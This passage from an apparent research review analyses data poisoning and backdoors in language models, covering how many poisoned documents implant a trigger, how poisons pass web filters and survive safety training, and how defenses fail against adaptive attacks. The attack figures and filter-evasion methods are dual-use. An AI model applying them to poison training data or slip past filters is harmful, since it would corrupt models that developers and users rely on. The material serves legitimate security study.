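| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |
| **All stages** | **0.13%** |

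The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Pages with their original comments pass at a rate of 7.2%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether a page passes.

Earlier work found 250 poisoned documents sufficient for a backdoor. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker could skip them. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so 250 successes would take roughly 6,300 comments.

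The first stage probably overstates the attacker's reach, because a page that shows comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. They also couldn't observe spam filters or moderators, which act after someone submits a comment.

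Some ways of putting text on other people's pages, such as advertising, don't get it into training data. An examination of more than a million advertising slots in archived pages found no advertiser's text, because a browser loads the advertisement only when someone opens the page. Even when 10,000 pages were loaded in a full browser, most advertisements sat in separate frames that text extraction can't read.

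### What the trained models learned

In a second experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web text mixed with poisons. Each poison was a short question and answer that praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favoring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51–57% of the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points for poisons written as dialogues between a user and an assistant, averaged over three pairs of companies.

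| Model | Stage | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | After pretraining | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million parameters | After instruction tuning | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After pretraining | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After instruction tuning | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The poisons clearly changed the pretrained models, but clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the remaining effect of 2 or 3 points in the largest model could be chance. Poisons without dialogue labels, which look most like ordinary comments, had no effect on that model after instruction tuning, even at the highest rate (−0.3 points). The test compares the probabilities of prepared sentences, so it doesn't measure how often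 a user would see a biased answer.

The two halves of the study are separate tests. The researchers mixed the poisons into text that had already been filtered, and they used only 40 different examples for each pair of companies. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per example, each example would have to be repeated about 260 times at the lowest poisoning rate and about 26,000 times at the highest. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, could easily remove real comments copied that often.

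### What crawlers have already collected

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for poisons already in Common Crawl's public archive. They studied tools that people use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain sends crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes traps them in an endless maze of generated pages. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that use such tools, each run by the tool's developer.

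One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. The researchers found it by searching the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls that had captured 36 of the maze's pages. One in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed FineWeb's filters when the researchers ran them themselves.

Pass rates vary widely between filters. The filters of one corpus passed 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's passed 13.0%, and those of C4, an older corpus, passed 50.8%. For real technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's text resembles, the rates were 0.2%, 0.3% and 55.3%. Poison Fountain's code passed a standard set of code filters 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code, although about two-thirds of the code samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors. In another test, removing the punctuation at the end of paragraphs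 lowered the pass rate of one kind of maze page under FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these filters check a document's form but not its correctness. They also tested three published sets of heuristic poisons, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of clean versions of the same text. They trained no models, so they can't say whether the collected pages would have had an effect.

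These results weaken the case for optimizing a poison to hide its purpose. A false statement in fluent prose already passes the filters because they don't screen for falsehood. The optimized poisons in *Winter Soldier* hide their purpose well, but they are garbled, and the filters do screen for poorly written text.

### What the route would do to an optimized poison

A heuristic poison that states a claim still works if its wording changes, but an optimized one may depend on its exact tokens. Carlini and colleagues trained only on images, and Graf and colleagues used ordinary sentences, so neither study tested whether an exact sequence of tokens would survive.

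Some data processing stages would probably leave the tokens intact. On Graf and colleagues' private test site, text extraction left a posted comment unchanged, and page-level filters keep or discard a page without editing it. But a web page stores characters, and the victim's tokenizer may divide them differently from the attacker's. The comment also follows the rest of the page, so the model predicts its words in a context the attacker left out of the optimization, which changes the gradient.

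Length is another constraint. A *Winter Soldier* passage has 256 tokens, or about 190 words, which is five times the length of the average comment in the HALFLIFE test. Developers also cut long documents to fit the length a model processes at once. A comment near the end of a long page could lose its last words or end up in a different training sequence from the text before it, though neither study measured this.

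Deduplication is a bigger obstacle for optimized poisons than for heuristic ones. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate pages made no difference, because the same comment can appear on many different pages. But *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on Dolma 3, describes a further step that removes passages repeated anywhere in the corpus. Someone spreading a claim can have a language model reword it for every page, but an attacker who has optimized 64 passages can't reword them without losing the optimization, and would have to compute many more.

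Rewriting would probably do the most damage. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their style. Graf and colleagues paraphrased about 300 poisoned pages for each of four types of attack:

| What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| A sentence repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger string | 6.7% |
| The claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

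This is the closest either study comes to testing exact sequences, and almost none survived. Garbled but real words might survive slightly more often than random characters, though a model prompted to write in an encyclopedic style would be unlikely to keep them.

Random losses are also a problem for poisons that work together. *Winter Soldier* relies on the combined gradient of 64 passages. If each has a 4% chance of reaching the corpus when posted in a comment, only about two or three would get in, and their combined gradient might point in a different direction. Posting more copies would help, but deduplication might remove them.

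An attacker could try to include these losses in the optimization, as Geiping and colleagues did with random shifts and flips of images. For text, the attacker would have to drop passages at random and paraphrase the rest. Paraphrasing provides no useful gradient, but Dataset Policy Gradient scores finished text and could in principle reward a generator for passages that still work after rewriting. Graf and colleagues tried a simpler version in which a language model revised comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters. The comments did not pass significantly more often, perhaps because the filters depend mostly on the rest of the page.

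## Fixed-text poisons in language-model pretraining

A heuristic poison takes almost no compute to make, so researchers can use nearly all their compute to train victim models. They have therefore tested fixed-text poisons in much larger pretraining runs than optimized ones. The largest victim model in *Winter Soldier*, which used optimized poisons, had 1.4 billion parameters, while the largest in a published pretraining study of fixed-text poisons had 13 billion.

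### Four attacks at a fixed percentage

Because pretraining is expensive, early poisoning research on large language models attacked only the later stages of training. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* instead poisoned the pretraining data and tested whether the effects survived the clean training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The clean training consisted of instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

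Each poison was a dialogue between a user and an assistant. An attacker doesn't know which markup the developer will use to separate the turns, so the researchers used the formats of five other chat models.

| Goal | What the poisoned dialogues show | Result after clean instruction and preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | A trigger, then random characters | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
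| Context extraction | A prompt and a trigger, then the same prompt repeated | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking | A harmful request and a trigger, then a harmful answer | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | A comparison, then an answer favoring one side (no trigger) | Models favored the promoted product or false claim more often |

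The jailbreaking poisons did affect the models, which often became incoherent when the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. The models had trained for only 5% as long as their public counterparts, and the 7B model averaged 51% on standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

To find the lowest rate that works, the researchers reduced the poisoning rate in tenfold steps to 0.0001%. They had the resources to do this only for denial of service, their strongest attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the lowest rate with a clear effect after the later training was 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

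All five model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisons or their share of the data. Because developers train larger models on more text, an attack that needs a fixed share would become harder as models grow.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by increasing model size and training data together. They followed Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for using compute efficiently, which gives a model about 20 training tokens per parameter.

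A later attack also aimed at denial of service but constructed its poisoned documents differently. Each one opens with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

This goal has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it during pretraining. They could not measure a jailbreak then, because a pretrained model continues harmful text whether or not a trigger is present. A jailbreak becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, so each measurement would require a finished pretraining run and another stage of training.

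Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes at 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data amount. They trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each number of documents, for a total of 72 runs.

To test each model, they had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged the text to have noticeably broken down if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

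The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need to match the 0.1% rate in the earlier study.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
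| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The 13B model learned the backdoor even though its training data contained only about one poisoned document per billion tokens. Souly and colleagues also found that models of different sizes learned it at similar points in training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

This result could come from two effects that cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The runs with half and double the data isolate dilution, because the clean data varies fourfold while the model stays the same. The number of poisons needed hardly changed, which suggests that dilution is weak. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger.

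The earlier study fits this count reasonably well. It found a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, while in the later study 420,000 were enough and 168,000 (100 documents) were not. The comparison is rough because the recipes differ and the earlier study measured the effect after instruction and preference training.

### How constant the count is

Souly and colleagues tried only three poison counts, so their end results can't rule out slow growth in the number of poisoned documents needed. That number could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest, which was trained on 22 times as much data. It would then be growing in proportion to about the 0.3 power of the dataset's size. The training curves are evidence against growth that fast, especially with 500 documents, where the curves for all models overlapped. But even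 if it continued, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would require only about 3.4 times as many documents as one of 260 billion, or roughly 850, compared with 58 times as many if the attack needed a fixed share of the corpus.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens, because the poisons had the same range of lengths in every run. The difference matters to an attacker who can only post short comments. If 420,000 poisoned tokens are necessary, the attacker would have to get 8,400 comments of 50 tokens into the corpus instead of 250.

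A second set of experiments varied how the poisons were spread through training. Souly and colleagues took Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. In each poisoned passage, they inserted a trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. This is a more specific change than gibberish, since the model has to keep writing meaningful text.

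Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen. Packing more of them into each batch made the attack less efficient. In one extreme test, with every passage in a batch poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 passages, to succeed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned passages in one update partly wastes them. An attacker whose documents land at random in a huge corpus avoids this problem, because two of them will rarely share a batch.

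### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, needed more poisons than Llama, but the number again hardly changed with dataset size.

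For a version of the GPT-3.5 attack that switches the answer to German, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate with $\beta$ poisons in a dataset of $n$ examples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 32 poisons among 1,000 examples and 37 among 100,000. These estimates are too low, since the measured numbers were between 50 and 90, but they show how slowly the requirement grows with the number of examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data too. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

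The Llama experiment provides limited evidence about dilution because the number of refusals always equaled the number of poisons. Only the harmless instructions grew independently, and they don't teach the model how to respond to a harmful request. A developer with a larger dataset might also include more refusals, and the experiment didn't test how many poisons would then be necessary. In the image experiments with *Nightshade*, the number of poisons had to grow with the number of clean images of related concepts. The two findings are compatible if the number of poisons needed depends on how much clean data competes with them, since an everyday word like "dog" has a lot of competing data and a rare trigger has almost none.

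### Why nobody optimized these poisons

Souly and colleagues don't explain why they used a fixed recipe. They knew of the alternative, since they cite *Winter Soldier* and note that its method makes data filtering less reliable as a defense. Compute is probably part of the reason. By the arithmetic in the earlier worked example, their 72 runs took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and optimizing one set of poisons directly against the 13B model with metagradients would take about 29 times as much.

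Methods that need less compute, such as gradient matching or metagradients on a small proxy, would have been feasible but would have made the results harder to interpret. If the researchers had optimized their poisons on a 600M model and the 13B model had needed more of them, they could not have told whether scale or poor transfer was responsible. A fixed recipe avoids this problem because it gives every model the same kind of poison.

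The fixed recipe worked with 250 documents, but an optimized attack might need fewer, which nobody has tested. Since the fixed recipe failed with 100 documents, an optimized attack that succeeded with 100 documents of the same length, against the same models, would show that optimization reduces the number needed. For this goal, the saving would be modest, because an attacker who can place 100 documents can often place 250. Optimization might help more by disguising the poison, since random tokens are easy for a filter to recognize.

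More complicated behavior could require more poisoned documents. Gibberish is an easy target because the model only has to stop making sense, and the German backdoor uses a language the model already knows. Souly and colleagues name backdoors in agents, which take actions such as running commands, as an open question. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor used more than 200 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents contain, though it may not have needed that many.

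### A theory of damage to clean performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how far poisoning damages the normal behavior that a backdoor attacker wants to preserve. If poisons make up a share $\rho$ of the training data, they measure the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\rho) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a matching clean model}} - 1 \approx C\rho^{\,a}$$

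The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison becomes rarer. If an attacker cuts the poison's share by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10 when $a$ is 0.5, 100 when $a$ is 1, and 10,000 when $a$ is 2.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A small share of poison moves the trained parameters by a distance proportional to $\rho$, as in the influence-function calculation behind Infusion. The clean model sits at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent must be a whole number, and generally 2, when every part of the problem is smooth. In their language models, however, the damage fitted a power law whose exponent was not a whole number, so they looked for a mechanism that could produce one.

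They found one in a form of linear regression that they could solve exactly. Each training example carries information about only one of the model's weights. The examples vary greatly in strength, and the probability that one is stronger than $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so extreme examples are more common when $q$ is small. The learner limits any example's contribution to a threshold $\tau$. A high threshold preserves more of the information in rare, strong examples, but it also gives each poison more influence. The best threshold balances these two errors, and the balance depends on how much data there is per weight.

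When each weight has only a few examples, a single poison can ruin the weight it lands on. The damage is then roughly

$$K\tau^{-q} + C'\rho\,\tau^2, \qquad \text{and the best threshold gives} \quad a = \frac{q}{q+2}$$

When each weight has many examples, every weight receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. The damage is roughly

$$\left(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\rho\,\tau\right)^2, \qquad \text{and the best threshold gives} \quad a = 2 - \frac{2}{q}$$

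The exponents come from setting the two terms in each formula equal. With few examples per weight, $\tau^{-q} = \rho\tau^2$ gives $\tau = \rho^{-1/(q+2)}$, and substituting this back gives damage proportional to $\rho^{\,q/(q+2)}$. For $q = 2$, the exponent is 0.5 with few examples per weight and 1 with many, so a small amount of poison does more harm when data is scarce. Simulations of the regression matched both formulas for $q$ from 1.5 to 4.

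The evidence from language models is less direct. Halder and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing heuristic poisons, which were dialogues where a trigger led to either random characters or a French translation. Perplexity on clean text rose with the share of poison roughly as a power law, but the exponent and constant $C$ drifted during training and changed with model size. To connect these results to the regression, they argue that stopping training early acts like the threshold $\tau$, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which its loss is nearly flat. This argument requires several assumptions, including that training happens to last about as long as the theory requires. The experiments therefore support the power law better than they support this explanation of it.

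The theory predicts damage to clean text, not the success of a backdoor, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a near-constant count. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. Both results can be true, and together they would favor the attacker. If 250 documents are enough at every size, their share of the data falls 22-fold between the 600M model and the 13B model. With an exponent of 1 and a fixed $C$, the side effects would also fall 22-fold while the backdoor stayed equally strong. This is an extrapolation, because $C$ grew with model size in the experiments and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very small shares.

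The regression suggests one way a constant count could arise. If a weight receives only poisoned examples, those examples determine its value, however much clean data the other weights receive. A trigger that never appears in clean text is in a similar position. Halder and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and a language model's weights are not separate in this way, but this explanation is consistent with the finding that extra clean data hardly dilutes a rare trigger.

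### What later training removes

In most of Souly and colleagues' runs, the training data still contained poisons late in pretraining. To see how long a backdoor lasts without them, they continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The German backdoor's success rate started near 100% and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisons into earlier batches. They tested only three mixtures and drew no rule from them.

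Clean training also made one backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this during clean training, while its response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A developer who tests a model with approximate triggers would therefore be less likely to find an older backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor more completely. When Souly and colleagues put all the Llama poisons at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with up to 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by fine-tuning models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 of these examples substantially weakened the backdoor, and its success rate was below 30% after 100. For Pythia, the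 success rate fell almost to zero.

This last test favors the defender because the new examples directly oppose the behavior the attacker wanted. Real safety training also opposes harmful answers, but it rarely addresses what a model does after an unknown string. That could explain why jailbreaking disappeared in the earlier study while gibberish and copied prompts remained. Another possible reason is that a pretrained model already continues harmful requests, so a poison that pairs such a request with a trigger and a harmful answer doesn't teach the model that the trigger matters. There may then be no separate triggered behavior to survive when safety training teaches the model to refuse.

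Other studies do not settle how long backdoors last. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived several stages of clean training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had implanted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Souly and colleagues did not put their 13B models through instruction and safety training, so it is unknown whether the backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot.

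### Poisoning more than one stage

An attacker may be able to poison more than one training stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data of Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They aimed for a jailbreak that works only when a trigger phrase is present.

The experiment began with supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each poisoned example had an ordinary English phrase added to the request and a harmful answer in place of the refusal. For preference training, the same phrase was added to some prompts, and their preferred and rejected answers were swapped. All of the poisons were heuristic because the poisoned examples were chosen at random and the trigger phrase was left unoptimized, so that its wording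 would not affect the comparison.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced it almost to zero in every model. A developer who tested only for fine-tuning poisons would conclude that the later stage had solved the problem. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, show what happened when the attacker also poisoned the preference data used for DPO:

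| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a 1.5% poisoning rate between the stages works better than using it all in one. The advantage over preference poisoning alone is only 7 percentage points. The two percentages that make up the 1.5% refer to different datasets, so their sum does not give a fixed number of poisons. The 0.5% of refusals amounts to only about 22 examples, and most of the effect clearly comes from the preference data.

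The evidence that the stages reinforce each other is stronger for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer first trains a reward model on the preference data and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect without a fine-tuning backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the refusals as well restored the backdoor in the larger models, although Qwen3 1.7B was resistant. Clean preference training had apparently suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor without erasing it.

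The order of the stages also mattered. When the developer applied clean DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, poisoning the reward model could no longer restore the fine-tuning backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO survived the next stage better. In another test, two attackers, unaware of each other, used different triggers at different stages. When both triggers appeared in one prompt, the later attacker's poison largely determined the response.

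Sanderson and colleagues leave pretraining poisons to future work. If later poison can revive a backdoor planted in pretraining in the same way, clean safety training that appears to remove the backdoor would be weaker evidence that the model is safe. To add the later poison, the attacker would still need access to the preference data, which is usually much smaller than a web corpus and easier for a developer to check.

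## What tests with simple poisons show about a defense

Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack is one example of how a defense can pass researchers' tests and still fail against an attacker who plans around it. Researchers usually conclude that a defense is robust after showing that it stops poisons made by a known recipe.

The bilevel notation shows where this argument goes too far. Let $F$ be the defense, written as a function that turns the collected data into the data the developer trains on. $\mathcal{C}$ is again the set of poisons the attacker may use, and $P_0$ is the particular set in the test. If ASR is the attack success rate on the trained model, then

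$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \text{ASR}\big(\theta^*(F(D \cup P))\big) \;\ge\; \text{ASR}\big(\theta^*(F(D \cup P_0))\big)$$

A defense is robust if even the strongest possible poison has little success against it, but a test measures only the success of the poisons it includes. If those poisons succeed, the strongest one would do at least as well, so the defense has failed. If they fail completely, a stronger poison might still succeed.

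A filter that discards every document to which a small language model assigns low probability would probably remove all 250 of Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents. But it would probably miss the product endorsements that Graf and colleagues wrote, because they are worded in ordinary English.

How well a defense works can also depend on the trigger. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used ONION, which looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent, to detect prompts that contain a backdoor trigger. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of prompts without a trigger, ONION caught 100% of prompts with one trigger but 4% of prompts with a different trigger, although the harmful requests came from the same dataset.

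Google researchers saw a similar result with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for a model to read while it works for someone else. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless text, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They expected the filter to help against only one of their three attack methods, because that method produces random-looking tokens while the other two produce natural sentences.

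The passages in *Winter Soldier* show that optimizing a poison does not make it fluent. The value of a test depends on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew about the defense and designed the poison to get past it.

### How often attacks meet a defense

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) identified 65 relevant papers, 35 of which examine whether an attack persists despite defenses. The most common defense was ONION, and nearly all the attacks still worked against it. Some used several trigger words at once, so that removing one made little difference to fluency. Others used grammatical phrases, or made a sentence structure or writing style the trigger.

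Other defenses did well against some poisons and badly against others. CUBE, which looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal representations, worked against triggers based on style but had almost no effect when the attacker combined many triggers. Several defenses look for examples whose labels don't match their content, so they perform poorly on clean-label poisons. All four papers that removed some of a poisoned model's weights, or mixed its weights with the original pretrained ones, found this effective.

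These counts show that researchers often test attacks against defenses, but not how hard they try to beat those defenses. Researchers who propose an attack choose which defenses to test it against, and they have a reason to choose ones it can beat. The review also doesn't count how many attacks were adaptive. The four successes for weight removal and mixing therefore don't show whether those methods would work against an attacker who had prepared for them.

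### What defense papers call adaptive

Some defense papers do include a section on adaptive attacks. Yi and colleagues propose BEAT, which looks for triggers in users' prompts while the model is in use. BEAT uses one harmful request that the model reliably refuses as a probe. When a prompt arrives, BEAT appends it to the probe, samples the first ten words of the model's reply ten times, and compares these samples with the model's replies to the probe alone. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model stops refusing, so its replies change sharply.

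BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen prompt with a trigger higher than a randomly chosen prompt without one. Yi and colleagues then tried two attacks that they describe as adaptive.

The first test reduced the number of poisons from 50 to 10, and the AUROC stayed above 99%. The attacker in this test uses no knowledge of the probe. The attack success rate also fell with the number of poisons, so the detector was tested against a weaker backdoor.

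The second attack used a sentence structure as the trigger. Yi and colleagues reasoned that appending the prompt to other text might disrupt the structure and hide the trigger from BEAT. The AUROC fell to 93.7%, or 96.5% when they averaged over three probes. This attack is a better test because it targets an assumption behind the detector, and it produced the lower score. But the trigger came from earlier work on text classifiers, and the attacker did not train the backdoor to avoid the probe. An attacker who knew about BEAT could try to teach the model to keep refusing whenever a prompt contains two unrelated requests. Neither attack shows whether that would weaken the backdoor.

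Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, defend models that summarize documents. Their attacker has no trigger and replaces some of the summaries in the fine-tuning data with ones that reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a social bias. The defense has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data, estimate the influence of every example on it, and keep the 20% with the most influence.
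2. Flag the examples in that group whose summaries fail an automatic check for one of the four kinds of damage.
3. Update the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples, which partly reverses what it learned from them.

The first step assumes that a poison must have unusual influence to work. To challenge that assumption, Thota and Nilizadeh built datasets in which a third of the poisons had high influence, a third medium and a third low. Recall, the share of poisons that the defense found, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The share of poisoned behavior that the third step removed fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%, although the paper's introduction gives a lower range of 78–82% under adaptive attack.

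The recall figures are hard to reconcile with the method. The second step can flag only examples that passed the first, so recall cannot exceed the share of poisons in the top 20%. Yet for one model and attack in the standard test, Thota and Nilizadeh report 93% recall with only 86% of the poisons in the top 20%. The numbers would fit if they calculated recall using only the poisons that reached the second step. That would leave out low-influence poisons, and the true recall against the spread-out attack would be well below 73.8%.

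Even taken at face value, the test covers only mild adaptation. The attacker changes how much influence the poisons have but still writes them by the same recipe, and the automatic checks in the second step test for exactly those four kinds of damage. A stronger attacker would search for summaries that pass the checks, or lower each poison's estimated influence while preserving its effect. Infusion shows that an attacker can differentiate an influence estimate with respect to a document, though its weak results on text suggest this would not be easy.

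### Poisons that pass the filters without optimization

An attacker may not need gradients to get past a filter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisons by prompting a language model. They built on subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences, even if the output is just strings of numbers. Subliminal learning largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, but Phantom Transfer works across families, and its poisons look like ordinary training data.

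The attacker begins with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, and chooses something for the victim to favor, such as the United Kingdom. The recipe has three steps:

1. Tell a teacher model to write with a positive feeling toward the target and to keep its answers short, then have it answer every instruction.
2. Delete any example that matches one of about 100 patterns of words associated with the target.
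3. Have a second language model, which has a description of the attack, read each remaining example three times, and delete those in which it detects any positive feeling toward the target.

Most of what remains has no visible connection to the target. For example, one printed example from the United Kingdom dataset explains an API as "A software intermediary." To measure success, Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model 50 variants of a question about its favorite thing in the target's category and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on short answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named it.

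They say the attack survives 11 data-level defenses, including a control that deletes a random 10% of the examples. Four of the others look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples. In the strongest setting, which they call "oracle", the defender knows the target, the method and the teacher model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after several of these defenses. Gemma-3, a model from a different developer, wrote the poisons.

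| Defense | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
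| Classifier trained on examples of the poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With 50 questions per figure, differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect, reducing three of the four success rates on this model by at least half, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, even though it correctly identified which of five datasets an example came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

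The same work shows that a defense can pass a simple test and fail a harder one. The word-frequency filter and the judge, without any special knowledge, each caught 100% of the poisons in a standard backdoor dataset, where the trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick". On the Phantom Transfer datasets, neither caught more than 6%, even in the oracle setting. They flagged a similar share of clean data, so they did no better than chance.

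The judge fails partly because the attacker had already run a judge of the same kind, using the same model, and deleted the examples it flagged. Phantom Transfer is therefore an adaptive attack as well as a heuristic one. The attacker restricts $\mathcal{C}$ to poisons that pass the filter by generating many examples and discarding those that fail. This requires no gradient, proxy training run or outer loop, and anyone can do it with a filter whose code or prompt is public.

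In the main experiments, all of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which puts the attacker in a much stronger position than posting comments on websites would. It also makes the test unfair to defenses that look for outliers, because the dataset had no clean examples for the poisons to stand out from. The success rate depended more on the share of poisons than on their number. 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Backdoors in pretraining, by contrast, need a nearly constant number of poisons regardless of dataset size. The difference probably arises because this attack has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts it.

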